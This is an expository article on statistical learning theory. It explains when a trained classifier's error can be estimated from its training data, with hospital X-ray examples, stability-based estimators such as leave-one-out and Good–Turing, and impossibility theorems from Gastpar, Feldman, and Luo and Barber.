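The equivalence also depends on allowing every input distribution. If a hospital knows a good deal about how its X-rays are distributed, learning can succeed even when uniform convergence fails.

In a 1991 example from Benedek and Itai, the inputs are random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1. One hypothesis labels every number positive. Each of the others labels some finite set of numbers positive and everything else negative. A single training example is enough for learning, because a random number has zero probability of being in any given finite set. If the label is positive, the correct hypothesis is "always positive", and if it is negative, "never positive" has an error of zero. But if the truth is "always positive", then however large the sample, some hypothesis labels exactly the sampled numbers positive and all others negative. That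 hypothesis has a training error of 0 and a true error of 1.

The training error fails as an estimate in that example, but an evaluator who knows that the inputs are uniform can work out every hypothesis's error from one label. Hopkins and colleagues therefore consider *uniform estimation*, which allows any estimation method as long as its estimates are accurate for all hypotheses at once. They prove that learning doesn't require uniform estimation either.

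In medical terms, the construction is a clinic that records $N$ yes-or-no findings for each patient. Each finding has a usual value, unknown to the clinic, and each patient departs from it with probability $\rho$, independently for each finding. Each hypothesis reports one finding as the diagnosis. Learning is easy because the true diagnosis, whichever finding it is, takes its usual value in all but a fraction $\rho$ of patients, so a learner can look at a few patients and always report the most common label.

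Estimating the error of every hypothesis is much harder. With $\rho = 0.1$, a hypothesis errs on 18 per cent of patients if its finding has the same usual value as the true one, and on 82 per cent if it has the opposite value. With a million findings and five patients, an average of ten findings will depart from their usual value in all five patients, since $10^6 \times 0.1^5 = 10$. Nothing in the sample distinguishes these from findings that really have the opposite usual value. The number of patients needed to get every finding right grows as $\log N$, while the number needed for learning doesn't grow. Hopkins and colleagues combine infinitely many such clinics, with ever more findings and ever less noise, into a single problem that is learnable but has no uniform estimator.

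Yet the error of the learner's own rule is easy to estimate here, since it equals $\rho$. An evaluator usually wants only the error of the program that training returned, not the errors of all the programs it could have returned.

### Why a tight bound is an estimator

For large networks, researchers have looked for bounds that use the particular hypothesis that training returned. Such a *generalization bound* has the form

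$$L_D(A(S)) < L_S(A(S)) + C(A(S), S),$$

where $A(S)$ is the hypothesis that algorithm $A$ returns on the sample $S$, and $C$ is some measure of complexity. It might depend on the size of the network's weights, for example, or on how much the training error rises when the weights change slightly.

These measures have a mixed record in experiments. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) computed more than 40 of them for over 10,000 image-recognition networks. Some failed surprisingly badly and others looked promising. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested whether 24 measures rise and fall with the gap between training and true error. Most did when the training set size changed, but every measure had at least one set of conditions in which it always moved in the opposite direction to the gap.

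Uniform convergence bounds can be tightened by dropping from the class every hypothesis that the algorithm doesn't return in practice. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) tightens the bound as far as this method allows, and gives examples of models trained by gradient descent whose accuracy it still fails to explain. A different kind of bound might still work, and Gastpar and colleagues set out to determine whether any bound could.

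They call a bound *uniformly tight* if, for every algorithm that returns hypotheses from the class and every realizable distribution,

$$L_S(A(S)) + C(A(S),S) - \varepsilon \;\leq\; L_D(A(S)) \;\leq\; L_S(A(S)) + C(A(S),S)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. If a bound with $\varepsilon = 0.03$ comes out at 0.12, the true error is between 0.09 and 0.12. The bound is then an estimate of the error, with tolerance $\varepsilon$. Conversely, adding $\varepsilon$ to any estimate with tolerance $\varepsilon$ gives an upper bound that is tight to within $2\varepsilon$.

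Gastpar and colleagues therefore study estimators instead of bounds, and define estimability in two ways, depending on what the evaluator knows. In the basic definition, the evaluator sees the sample and the hypothesis, but not the algorithm that connects them. A class is $(\varepsilon, \delta, n)$-*estimable* if there is a single function $E$ such that, for all algorithms $A$ and all realizable distributions $D$,

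$$\Pr_{S \sim D^n}\,[\,|E(A(S), S) - L_D(A(S))| < \varepsilon\,] \geq 1-\delta.$$

This standard is demanding because it covers the algorithm that returns the hypothesis whose error $E$ estimates least accurately on that distribution. An estimator that meets it must therefore be accurate for all hypotheses at once, as in uniform estimation.

The other definition, *algorithm-dependent estimability*, gives the evaluator a complete description of the algorithm. An algorithm $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta, n)$-estimable if some function $E(A, S)$ satisfies the same inequality on every realizable distribution. $E$ can use the description in any way, including to rerun the algorithm on parts of the sample, so cross-validation is a special case.

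### If the evaluator doesn't know the algorithm

If no algorithm can learn every distribution in the collection from so few examples, any valid error bound is loose in at least one case. Suppose a developer chooses the program with the smallest bound among those that fit the sample. On some distribution this program has a large error, so its bound must also be large. The perfect program for that distribution also fits the sample, and its bound is at least as large because the developer chose the smallest. An algorithm that always returns that perfect program therefore has zero error but a large bound.

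Theorem 2 of Gastpar and colleagues shows that such failures are common. In an example with $d$ X-rays that the class can label in every possible way, each patient's image is a random one of these, and each of the $2^d$ labellings is equally likely to be the truth. The training sample has $n \leq d/2$ examples. We can then compare two situations.

- The developer's algorithm returns one particular labelling whenever it fits the sample, and by luck this labelling is the truth. The error is 0.
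- The developer's algorithm returns a random labelling from among those that fit the sample. It is right on the X-rays in the sample and wrong on about half of the others.

The evaluator sees a sample and a labelling that fits it. Given the sample, all labellings that fit are equally likely to be the truth and equally likely to be the random choice. The evaluator's data therefore have the same distribution in both situations, and so does any estimate based on them.

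With 1,000 X-rays and a sample of 500, about 393 different images appear in the sample, because some come up more than once. The random labelling is wrong on about half of the remaining 607, for an error of about 30 per cent. An estimate that must be close to 0 in one situation and close to 30 per cent in the other has to miss by at least 15 points in one of them. The theorem uses a simpler count, as if all $n$ images were different, and puts the miss at about

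$$\frac{d-n}{4d},$$

or 12.5 points here. Any estimator that comes this close in at least half of the lucky cases must miss by about this much or more in nearly half of the random ones.

The same argument works for any finite collection of realizable distributions that is too hard to learn. Gastpar and colleagues call a setting overparameterized if, over a random member of the collection and a random sample of size $n$, no algorithm gets its error below $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\beta$. Their Theorem 1 shows that the class is then not $(\alpha/2, \beta/2, n)$-estimable.

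Margin bounds, for example, are small when all the training examples lie far from the boundary between positive and negative predictions. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere, a flat cut through the centre separates the labels, and an algorithm returns this cut whenever it fits the sample. The cut has zero error, but some training examples will almost certainly lie very close to it, so the margin is tiny and the bound is large.

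It is less clear how much Theorem 2 matters for real X-rays. Gastpar and colleagues stress that the setting is ordinary and could be a standard collection of natural images, with half as many training examples as images. But the theorem averages over all possible labellings, and almost all of these look like coin tosses, whereas real diagnoses depend on what is in the image. If an evaluator can describe that dependence and use it to rule out most labellings, the theorem's setting no longer applies.

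### If the evaluator knows the algorithm

The argument also relied on the evaluator not knowing the algorithm. An evaluator who knew that the program was fixed in advance could treat the training sample as a fresh test, and one who knew that it was chosen at random would expect an error of 30 per cent. Knowing the algorithm therefore solves this problem, but Gastpar and colleagues use *parity functions* to show that it doesn't always help.

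A parity function takes a string of bits and returns 1 if an odd number of the bits in a fixed subset are 1. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so when the inputs are uniformly random, a learner that returns a parity function has an error of either 0 or 1/2.

In a first example with three bits, the learner sees two training strings, 110 with label 1 and 001 with label 0. The first string shows that the true subset contains exactly one of bits 1 and 2, and the second shows that it doesn't contain bit 3. So the label is either bit 1 or bit 2. If the learner ignores bit 1 whenever it can, it returns "the label is bit 2". The evaluator knows all this, but still can't tell whether the error is 0 or 1/2.

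In general, let the truth be a random parity function on the first $n+1$ bits. These functions form a vector space of dimension $n+1$. The functions that ignore bit 1 form a subspace of dimension $n$, and the learner returns one of these whenever one fits the $n$ training examples.

Without bit 1, the $n$ examples form the rows of an $n \times n$ table of random bits. Suppose the table has full rank, which means that no row is a sum of other rows (with $1+1=0$) and no row is all zeros. The examples then determine everything about the true subset except whether it contains bit 1, so exactly two functions fit them, one with bit 1 and one without. The learner returns the function without bit 1. Since both functions were equally likely before the sample and fit it equally well, the learner's error is 0 or 1/2 with equal probability.

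The chance of full rank follows from adding the rows one at a time. The first row must not be all zeros, which has probability $1 - 2^{-n}$. If the first $k$ rows are independent, their sums make up $2^k$ of the $2^n$ possible rows, and the next row must avoid all of these. Multiplying the probabilities gives

$$\prod_{j=1}^{n} (1 - 2^{-j}),$$

which falls to about 0.289 as $n$ grows. When the table has full rank, an estimate of 0 misses by 1/2 half the time, an estimate of 1/2 does the same, and an estimate of 1/4 always misses by 1/4. No estimate comes closer than 1/4 more than half the time. So every estimator misses by at least 1/4 with probability at least $0.289/2$, or about 0.144. This is the 0.14 of Gastpar and colleagues' Theorem 5, which covers every learner with a linear preference of this kind, whichever subspace it favours.

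If the learner makes no random choices and has at least six training examples, the probability rises to 0.32. The increase comes from samples that leave several candidates within the favoured subspace. A learner that makes no random choices returns one of them, and the evaluator can't tell whether it is the right one. But error here is averaged over the learner's random choices, so a learner that picks at random between two such candidates has error 1/4 whichever of them is the truth, and the evaluator can answer 1/4.

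A wrong parity function errs on half of all inputs, so five new labeled examples would reveal the error with probability 31/32. But when only two candidates remain, any example that rules out the wrong one also identifies the right one, so a learner with such an example in its training sample would have found the correct function.

### Eleven labels

The result is much stronger when there are more possible labels. Let each input be a string of numbers from 0 to 10. Each hypothesis multiplies every number in the string by a fixed coefficient, adds up the results and returns the remainder after division by 11. Two different hypotheses agree on only 1/11 of all inputs, so the error is either 0 or $10/11$, about 0.91.

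The learner again ignores the first number whenever it can, and the true first coefficient is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Random tables of numbers from 0 to 10 have full rank with probability about 0.90, far more often than tables of bits. The learner finds exactly the right function about 91 per cent of the time if the true coefficient is 0, but less than 1 per cent of the time if it is 1. In most cases the sample looks the same whichever value is true.

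Gastpar and colleagues prove (Theorem 4) that every estimator is off by at least $5/11$, about 0.45, with probability above 0.4. An evaluator who ignored the sample and tossed a coin to choose between 0 and 0.91 would be wrong half the time. An estimator with complete knowledge of the sample and the algorithm can do only slightly better, and this advantage vanishes as the number of labels grows.

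### The trade-off between learning and estimating

Both examples follow a pattern that Gastpar and colleagues state in general form in their Theorem 3. Divide a collection of distributions into a favoured part, on which the learner does well, and an unfavoured part. For simplicity, let the parts be equally large. Four conditions describe the situation:

- On a random favoured distribution, the learner's error is below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.
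- Over the whole collection, every algorithm has an error of at least $\alpha$ with probability at least $\beta$.
- Samples from the two parts overlap by $\gamma$. That is, one can draw a sample from each part in such a way that the two samples are identical with probability $\gamma$.
- The error level $\alpha$ is larger than $\varepsilon$.

Every estimator then misses by at least $(\alpha - \varepsilon)/2$ with probability at least

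$$\eta = \frac{\gamma}{2} + \beta - \delta - \frac{1}{2}.$$

This follows because the learner has an error of $\alpha$ or more with probability at least $\beta$ overall but at most $\delta$ on the favoured part, so the probability on the unfavoured part is at least $2\beta - \delta$. If we draw a pair of overlapping samples, one from each part, then with probability at least $\gamma + 2\beta - 2\delta - 1$ the samples are identical and the learner's error is at most $\varepsilon$ on the favoured distribution and at least $\alpha$ on the unfavoured one. The estimator gives the same number for both, but the true errors are at least $\alpha - \varepsilon$ apart, so it misses one of them by at least half that distance. Averaging over the two parts halves the probability, which gives $\eta$.

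In the example with 11 labels, $\varepsilon$ is 0 and $\alpha$ can be as close to $10/11$ as one likes. For large $n$, the formulas in the paper give $\gamma \approx 0.910$, $\beta \approx 0.541$ and $\delta \approx 0.090$, so

$$\eta \approx 0.455 + 0.541 - 0.090 - 0.5 = 0.406.$$

For parity functions the same calculation gives only 0.025, which is why Gastpar and colleagues count the cases directly there.

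Since $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both appear with a minus sign, the guarantee that estimation fails gets stronger as the learner gets better on the favoured part. The learner's total success is limited, so doing better in some cases widens the gap between success and failure, and the sample often can't show which has occurred. But a bad learner's error can also be hard to estimate. Reversing all the predictions of any algorithm covered by the theorem for yes-or-no labels makes it do terribly on the favoured part, but leaves its error exactly as hard to estimate, because the new error is always 1 minus the old one.

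### Where the conflict disappears

The trade-off requires a learner that succeeds on some distributions, fails on others, and gets similar samples from both. Two simple learners from the first section avoid it. One is the constant predictor, however bad it is, and the other is the learner whose error is close to zero on every distribution in the collection. This is why the noisy clinic posed no difficulty for the learner that always reports the most common label.

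But Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* that a good learner for a collection doesn't make other algorithms estimable on it. In the noisy clinic, for example, suppose an algorithm looks at four patients and picks a finding that is present in exactly two of them. That finding's usual value is then equally likely to be "yes" or "no". If $\rho = 0.1$, the algorithm's error is 18 or 82 per cent, with equal probability, and every estimate misses by at least 32 percentage points half the time. The accurate learner would help more if the clinic knew how its patients' findings were distributed, because the clinic could then calculate how often the learner's rule and the algorithm's rule disagree. The algorithm's error would differ from that figure by at most the learner's error.

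Whether the error can be estimated also depends on the size of the set of possible error regions, meaning the sets of inputs that the algorithm might get wrong. Feldman and colleagues show that if the VC dimension of these regions grows more slowly than the sample size $n$, the training error becomes an accurate estimate of the true error as $n$ grows. They also construct a case where the VC dimension is at most $n+1$ and no method can estimate the error reliably, however large $n$ is. This case needs only on the order of $n^2$ possible inputs, whereas the parity example uses exponentially many. So estimation can fail without an exponentially large set of inputs, and even when the VC dimension is finite at each sample size.

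### Do the theorems apply to real networks?

Gastpar and colleagues call the interpretation of their results "a matter of some debate". They think Theorem 2 covers most bounds based on VC dimension, weight size, margins or the flatness of the training error around the final weights, because these bounds depend only on the class, the hypothesis and the sample. If they are right, none of these bounds can be uniformly tight for large networks.

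Gastpar and colleagues also list reasons why others might disagree. One is that their definition of overparameterization may not fit the cases people care about. More common definitions depend only on the network, for example on whether it has more parameters than training examples or can fit arbitrary labels. They argue that these conditions typically imply theirs, which is true if the collection of distributions is broad enough. But their definition also depends on that collection, so the same network with the same 500 X-rays may be overparameterized for the collection of all possible labellings and not for a narrower collection on which some algorithm always succeeds. The number of parameters is therefore not enough to determine whether the theorems apply to a hospital, because that also depends on which distributions its evaluator is willing to rule out.

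Another objection is that uniform tightness may be the wrong goal. A user needs a bound that is tight for one trained network, and can often check this with a test set. Gastpar and colleagues accept that this position is reasonable but reply, in effect, that a theory of generalization should predict in advance when an algorithm will do well, which a test set can't do.

The relevance of parity functions is also questionable, because a parity function changes its value whenever one of the bits it depends on changes, and few real diagnoses behave like that. Gastpar and colleagues answer that even simple networks can represent parity functions, and that some specially designed networks provably learn a suitable subset of them by stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method. They conclude only that the theorems are relevant to at least some networks. Nobody has given such a proof for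 a network trained on chest X-rays.

Some bounds for real networks do give useful numbers. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy computed bounds for networks trained on handwritten digits that were better than the trivial bound from random guessing. These were among the first such bounds for networks with more parameters than training examples. Gastpar and colleagues don't dispute the numbers, but argue that the bounds are small only because of unstated assumptions, for instance that on such data gradient descent finds a flat minimum of the training error close to its starting point. Other bounds, based on how much information the trained network contains about its sample, can be tight because they depend on both the algorithm and the distribution. But in their view these bounds explain little more than a test set would about why the network did well.

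They recommend that anyone who proposes a bound for overparameterized models state what makes it tight. This could be a restriction that explicitly excludes the distributions on which the bound is loose, or a property of the algorithm, such as stability, that prevents it from learning any favoured part of the kind that Theorem 3 requires.

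## Which learners have errors that can be estimated from their training data?

The parity learner's error was impossible to estimate because one more example could have turned a model that is wrong half the time into a perfect one. Many learners never change so abruptly. If a hospital trains a program on 5,000 diagnosed X-rays, and 4,262 of them would have produced a program that is about as accurate, it can estimate the error by training a second program on those 4,262 and testing it on the other 738.

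The hospital first trains a model on the 4,262 cases and measures its error rate on the other 738, which estimates the model's true error rate to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. It then trains the final program on all 5,000. If the true error rates of the model and the final program differ by at most 2 points with probability at least 97 per cent, the measured rate is within 7 points of the final program's true error rate with probability at least 92 per cent, even though the final program has not been tested on any new cases.

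This argument requires *loss stability*, which means that removing a block of training examples barely changes the learner's population error. The models trained with and without the block may make different mistakes, as long as their error rates are about equal. Gastpar and colleagues (2025) prove that every learner with enough loss stability on a collection of distributions has a tight generalization bound on that collection.

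### Leaving out one example at a time

A hospital with only 500 X-rays can't set aside 738 for testing. It can instead train on 499, test the resulting model on the one left out, and repeat this for each of the 500. The share of wrong predictions is the *leave-one-out* estimate.

Feldman and colleagues analyse this estimate for any *data-dependent event*. A known rule $G$ turns the sample $S$ into a set $G(S)$ of possible cases, and the evaluator wants $D(G(S))$, the probability that a new case falls in that set. If $h_S$ is the model that a learner returns, then the choice

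$$G(S) = \{(x,y) : h_S(x) \neq y\}$$

makes $D(G(S))$ the model's population error. The training error is the share of the sample that lies in $G(S)$. The leave-one-out estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\,[\,(x_i,y_i) \in G(S^{-i})\,],$$

where $S^{-i}$ is the sample without its $i$th example.

Its accuracy depends on the learner's *deletion stability* $\gamma$, the probability that a new case lies in exactly one of the sets $G(S)$ and $G(S^{-n})$, averaged over samples. For a yes-or-no classifier, $\gamma$ is how often the removal of one training example changes the diagnosis of a new patient. If the order of the examples doesn't matter to the learner, the mean squared error of the leave-one-out estimate is at most

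$$\frac{1}{2n} + 3\gamma.$$

Feldman and colleagues apply this classical bound for learners to events of every kind. The proof expands the squared error into terms that involve two examples each. Both examples are new to a model trained without either of them. Stability makes that model nearly interchangeable with the models used in the estimate, so the estimate behaves almost like a count of mistakes on fresh data.

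A learner that gives each new X-ray the diagnosis of the most similar training X-ray always has zero training error, because every training X-ray is most similar to itself. It can fit any labels, so uniform convergence doesn't help either. But removing one training X-ray can change the diagnosis only for new patients whose closest match it was. Leaving ties aside, each of the $n$ training X-rays is equally likely to be the closest, so $\gamma$ is at most $1/n$ and the mean squared error is at most $3.5/n$. The estimate is then typically off by at most about 8 percentage points with 500 X-rays and 2 points with 10,000. According to *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrak, 2018), Rogers and Wagner began the study of stability in 1978 with rules of this kind.

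A learner's error can be estimated even if the learner is inaccurate. For example, if similar X-rays often have different diagnoses, the closest-match rule will have a large error, and the leave-one-out estimate will also be large.

### Counting what the sample has missed

The leave-one-out estimate is closely related to a well-known estimate outside machine learning. Suppose a naturalist catches 500 butterflies and wants the probability that the next one will belong to a species not yet in the collection. Counting the butterflies in the catch that belong to uncollected species doesn't help, because the count is always zero. The naturalist can instead remove each butterfly in turn and check whether its species is missing from the other 499, which happens exactly when the species occurs once in the catch. If 60 species occur once, the estimate is $60/500$, or 12 per cent.

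This is the *Good–Turing estimator*, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Its deletion stability is at most $1/n$. Adding a butterfly to the other $n-1$ changes the set of unseen species only if its species was new. If that species makes up a share $p$ of the population, the next butterfly belongs to it with probability $p$, and none of the other $n-1$ does with probability $(1-p)^{n-1}$. The product $p(1-p)^{n-1}$ is never more than $1/n$, so the mean squared error is again at most $3.5/n$, however many species there are.

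Feldman and colleagues use the estimator for classifiers that memorize their exceptions. Developers often patch a finished model with a table of corrections for its known mistakes. Suppose a triage program reads a form with a few dozen yes-or-no findings, and each combination of findings has one correct diagnosis. The developer trains a simple base rule on 500 patients, and it misdiagnoses 60 of them. The developer then adds a table with the correct diagnoses for those patients' combinations of findings, so the patched program gets all 500 right.

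Its training error is therefore zero, but the evaluator can still estimate its true error. If the base rule comes from a small class, it errs on about $60/500$, or 12 per cent, of all patients. The table corrects those whose combination is already in it. Of the 60 misdiagnosed patients, suppose 25 had a combination that some other patient in the sample shared, and 35 had one that occurred only once. If we remove each patient in turn, the table built from the others would still have covered the 25 but not the 35. So the table corrects errors for about 5 per cent of all patients, and the remaining error is about $12 - 5 = 7$ per cent. In general, the estimate is

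$$\frac{\text{number of examples that the base rule gets wrong and that occur only once}}{n},$$

which is the Good–Turing estimate restricted to the base rule's errors. If the inputs were X-rays, which practically never repeat exactly, all 60 would occur once and the estimate would be 12 per cent. That is the right answer, since a table of exact images never helps a new patient.

If the base rule comes from a class of VC dimension $d$, with $1 \leq d \leq n$, the mean squared error of this estimate is at most a constant times

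$$\frac{d\,\ln(en/d)}{n}.$$

For threshold rules and 10,000 patients, this expression is about 0.001, which corresponds to a typical estimation error of 3 percentage points, ignoring the constant factor. The guarantee holds even if no rule in the class describes the true diagnoses well. If the base rule's error region carries little information $I$ about the sample, a similar guarantee holds with $(I+1)/n$ in place of this expression.

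The estimate also needs only one training run, whereas leave-one-out needs $n$, and it can succeed where leave-one-out fails. Feldman and colleagues describe a base learner that returns a perfect rule when the sample size is odd and a rule that errs on every rare combination when it is even. Suppose half the patients have rare combinations, spread so thinly that few repeat. When trained on 500 patients, the patched program errs on nearly half of new ones. But every leave-one-out run trains on 499 patients and gets a perfect rule, so the leave-one-out estimate is zero, like the training error. The restricted count correctly gives about one half.

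It isn't enough, however, for the base rule's training error to be close to its true error. In another construction, if the sample passes a check that keeps the training error accurate, the base rule errs on exactly those combinations that occur once in the sample. The table then corrects all the rule's mistakes, so the patched program is perfect. The restricted count still includes all those combinations and can give an estimated error of about 37 per cent. The VC condition excludes such cases because the errors of a base rule from a small class can't match the sample so closely.

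Real patches usually correct inputs similar to a stored exception as well as identical ones. Feldman and colleagues extend the estimator to such patches but leave open how accurate it is, because one stored exception may then change the answers for a large share of patients.

### When the training error itself is enough

Some learners are so stable that their training error, or training loss, is already a good estimate. Feldman and Vondrak study *uniform stability*, which requires that replacing any one training example changes the loss on every possible case by at most $\gamma$. Deletion stability, by contrast, only limits the average change on a new case. For a loss between 0 and 1, they prove that the mean squared difference between training loss and population loss is at most

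$$16\gamma^2 + \frac{2}{n}.$$

Penalising large weights can make a learner uniformly stable. Suppose a learner minimises its training loss plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, where $w$ is the list of weights. If the loss is convex in the weights and doesn't change too steeply, then $\gamma = 1/(\lambda n)$. With 10,000 examples, the typical miss is at most 4.2 points for $\lambda = 0.01$ and at most 1.5 for $\lambda = 0.1$. But a larger penalty also pulls the weights towards zero, which can make the model worse. In this setting the best guarantee on the population loss comes with $\gamma$ on the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a developer may have to accept a less accurate model to estimate its loss more precisely.

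*A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Liu and Lu, 2020) proves that the gap between training and population loss can be on the order of $\gamma + 1/\sqrt{n}$. This matches the best upper bounds up to logarithmic factors, so no general guarantee can improve on them by more than those factors.

For the zero–one loss, uniform stability is almost impossible unless training is random. This loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so it can only change by 1. If training is deterministic and the stability bound $\gamma$ is below 1, replacing one training example never changes the loss on any case. Replacing all the examples one after another then has no effect either, so the learner must ignore its data. When training is random, the loss becomes a probability of error, which can change by small amounts.

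*Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_\alpha$* (Momeni Hamaneh, Mojahedian and Yassaee, 2026) studies learners that choose a model at random, with probabilities that fall exponentially as training loss rises. If the loss is bounded and how strongly the learner favors low loss is fixed, changing one of the $n$ training examples changes these probabilities by only about $1/n$. The paper's bounds limit the average gap between training and population loss. An evaluator needs more than this, because large gaps in opposite directions can average to zero.

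### Learners whose error stays hidden

The learners discussed so far are each stable in some sense. Gastpar and colleagues also prove that some preferences make a learner so unstable that nobody can estimate its error. Their earlier theorem for parity functions relied on the algebra of those functions, which the 2025 results don't need.

The question is whether an error is *estimable on average*, meaning that for a distribution drawn at random from a finite collection and a sample drawn from that distribution, the estimator comes within $\varepsilon$ of the error with probability at least $1-\delta$. This is easier than succeeding on every distribution in the collection, so proving that estimation fails on average is a stronger result than proving that it fails on some distribution. The learner has a favoured set $F$ of functions and returns a member of $F$ whenever one fits the sample.

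Suppose $F$ contains about $2^m$ functions, where $m$ is the number of training examples, and any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs. Gastpar and colleagues call such functions *nearly orthogonal*. Each wrong function fits all the examples with probability about $2^{-m}$, so on average about one wrong function fits along with the true one. If these events were independent, exactly one wrong function would fit with probability about 0.37. In that case, as in the parity example, the error would be 0 or about 1/2 with equal probability, so any estimate would miss by about 1/4 or more with an overall probability of at least 0.18. Near-orthogonality makes the events nearly independent only in pairs, and the theorem gives a slightly lower bound on this probability, 0.16, for every estimator.

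If a class has a large VC dimension $d$ and the sample has at most $\sqrt{d}/10$ examples, then the class has a subset that makes error estimation unreliable for every learner that favours it. On a suitable collection of distributions, every estimator of such a learner's error is off by at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/6. With 500 X-rays, the theorem applies only if the VC dimension is at least 25 million, which a large network can reach.

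The theorem doesn't show that any training procedure in use favours such a subset. According to Feldman and colleagues, the construction behind it is a random code, so the favoured functions look random. The error of a network biased towards simpler patterns may still be estimable.

With many more than $d$ examples, the training error of every function in the class is accurate, so this kind of failure is impossible. For some classes, though, it can occur with almost $d$ examples. The parity functions on $n+1$ bits, for instance, have VC dimension $n+1$, and the learner in the earlier theorem had $n$ examples. Nobody has shown whether every class of VC dimension $d$ contains a subset for which the failure occurs with samples much larger than $\sqrt{d}$.

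A similar gap exists for the number of possible inputs. In Feldman and colleagues' example, which has on the order of $n^2$ inputs, every estimator has a mean squared error of at least 1/576, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 4 percentage points. If the number of inputs grows more slowly than $n$, the training error is always a good estimate of the true error. It is not known whether estimation can fail between these two sizes.

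### The uncertainty that the sample leaves

All these failures happen because the sample is compatible with several distributions on which the learner has different errors. Gastpar and colleagues make this exact with what their abstract calls "a simple characterization". Draw a distribution at random from the collection, then a sample $S$ from it, and let $L$ be the learner's error. Given $S$, the value of $L$ still depends on which distribution produced the sample. The best estimate under squared error is the conditional mean of $L$ given $S$, and its mean squared error is

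$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,\mathrm{Var}(L \mid S)\,].$$

An accurate estimator exists exactly when this average variance is small. If some estimator comes within $\varepsilon$ of the error with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average variance is at most $\varepsilon^2 + \delta$.

In the earlier example with 10 test labels and 1,025 programs, the developer could face a tie between the perfect program and one random guesser. The chosen program's accuracy is then either 1 or 1/2, with a variance of 1/16. Feldman and colleagues prove that, with $n$ labels and $2^n+1$ programs, such a tie happens with probability at least 1/4 for every $n$, so no estimator can have a mean squared error below 1/64.

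That choice is also unstable. Suppose the developer picks the first program on the list with a perfect score. With one fewer label, about two guessers would have a perfect score on average, instead of one, and the developer would pick a different program about 28 per cent of the time.

The variance characterization shows what an estimator has to overcome, but it is hard to apply to a real network because an evaluator would have to list the distributions the hospital might face and work out how plausible each one is given the sample. It also doesn't identify which features of a training procedure keep the variance small. Gastpar and colleagues still list it as an open question whether a single quantity is both necessary and sufficient for a tight bound. Feldman and colleagues likewise have no complete characterization for estimators that must work on every distribution.

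### Judging a training method instead of a model

Stability can help estimate the error of the model that a learner returned, but it helps much less with estimating the learner's expected error over training samples of size $n$. Luo and Barber prove that estimating this expected error is hard for any evaluator who can run the training procedure but not read its code, unless the evaluator has many times $n$ examples.

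Suppose the evaluator has $N$ labelled examples and wants to show that a method's expected error is below $\tau$. The test may wrongly approve a bad method with probability at most $\alpha$. Let the method's actual expected error be $R$, which is below $\tau$. As with the rare case in the first section, a rival method may behave identically unless its training sample contains one particular marker image, which makes it return an always-wrong model. Suppose too that the marker makes up a share $c$ of the population, with $c$ chosen so that

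$$(1-c)^n = \frac{1-\tau}{1-R}.$$

A training sample misses the marker with this probability, so the rival's expected error is at least $\tau$ and the test should reject it. But with probability $(1-c)^N$ the marker is also missing from the evaluator's own data. There are too many possible images for the evaluator to hit on the marker by inventing data, so in that case the rival looks exactly like the good method. The probability of approving the good method is therefore at most

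$$\alpha\left(\frac{1-R}{1-\tau}\right)^{N/n}.$$

If a method is perfect, the training size is 500, $\tau = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, an evaluator with 1,000 labelled X-rays can approve the method at most 6.2 per cent of the time. That is barely more often than a test that ignores the data and approves 5 per cent of all methods. The bound also covers cross-validation, so using it doesn't help. To be sure of approving the method, the evaluator needs at least 14,217 X-rays. A simple procedure does it with 14,529. It splits them into 29 groups of 501, trains on 500 from each group, tests on the one left over, and approves the method if all 29 tests succeed. To approve a single finished model, 29 fresh X-rays are enough if the model makes no mistakes on them.

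The rival is very stable, so a stability assumption does not rule it out. In this example, $c$ is about 0.0002. Removing an example changes the returned model only if that example is the sole marker in the sample, so $\gamma$ is at most 0.0002. Leave-one-out therefore estimates the returned model's error, which is either 0 or 1, with a typical miss of at most 4 points. But the evaluator still can't determine from it how often the rival would return the bad model. Luo and Barber prove that this difficulty persists under stability assumptions in general. It disappears only when a learner is so stable that its models hardly vary from one sample to another.

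The same argument limits tests of stability itself. Suppose a different rival learner, when the marker is present, returns a perfect model if the number of examples is even and an always-wrong model if it is odd. Removing any other example then reverses every diagnosis. To show that this happens for fewer than 10 per cent of samples, an evaluator again needs about 28 times as many examples as the learner uses.

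An evaluator can still check for instability around the given sample by removing examples and retraining. For yes-or-no diagnoses, two models differ in correctness exactly where their answers differ, so unlabelled X-rays are enough to measure how much each removal changes the model. If the marker were in the sample, a few retrainings would expose the second rival. If it weren't, they would correctly show no instability around that sample.

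### Are neural networks stable?

Feldman and colleagues note that large networks often fit their training data almost perfectly and still err on more than 20 per cent of new cases. Such networks can't be uniformly stable to any useful degree. Feldman and Vondrak give the standard result that if a learner is uniformly stable with parameter $\gamma$, the average gap between its training and population loss is at most $\gamma$, so an average gap of 0.2 means that $\gamma$ is at least 0.2.

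Networks with zero training error can still have deletion stability or loss stability. The closest-match rule also has zero training error and possibly a large true error, but leave-one-out can estimate that true error. The question for networks is whether removing a few training examples changes their answers, or their overall accuracy, on new cases.

Existing proofs mostly cover learners simpler than deep networks. When the loss is smooth and convex in the weights, gradient descent is uniformly stable if the sum of its step sizes is not too large. Hardt and colleagues, who proved this in 2016, conjectured that stability could also explain why deep networks generalize. But a deep network's loss is not convex in its weights, so small changes in the data could lead training to a different solution. Feldman and colleagues give this as a reason why the leave-one-out guarantee may not apply.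 Leave-one-out also takes a lot of compute, because the network must be trained $n$ times.

*Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) studies deep networks that fit all the training data with the smallest possible weights, and derives their stability from that of a smaller network inside them. If the inner network's stability parameter shrinks as any positive power of $1/n$, the gap between training and population loss goes to zero. The parameter has to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the variance of the trained network to go to zero as well. Anyone applying these results would still have to check whether their own network meets the conditions.

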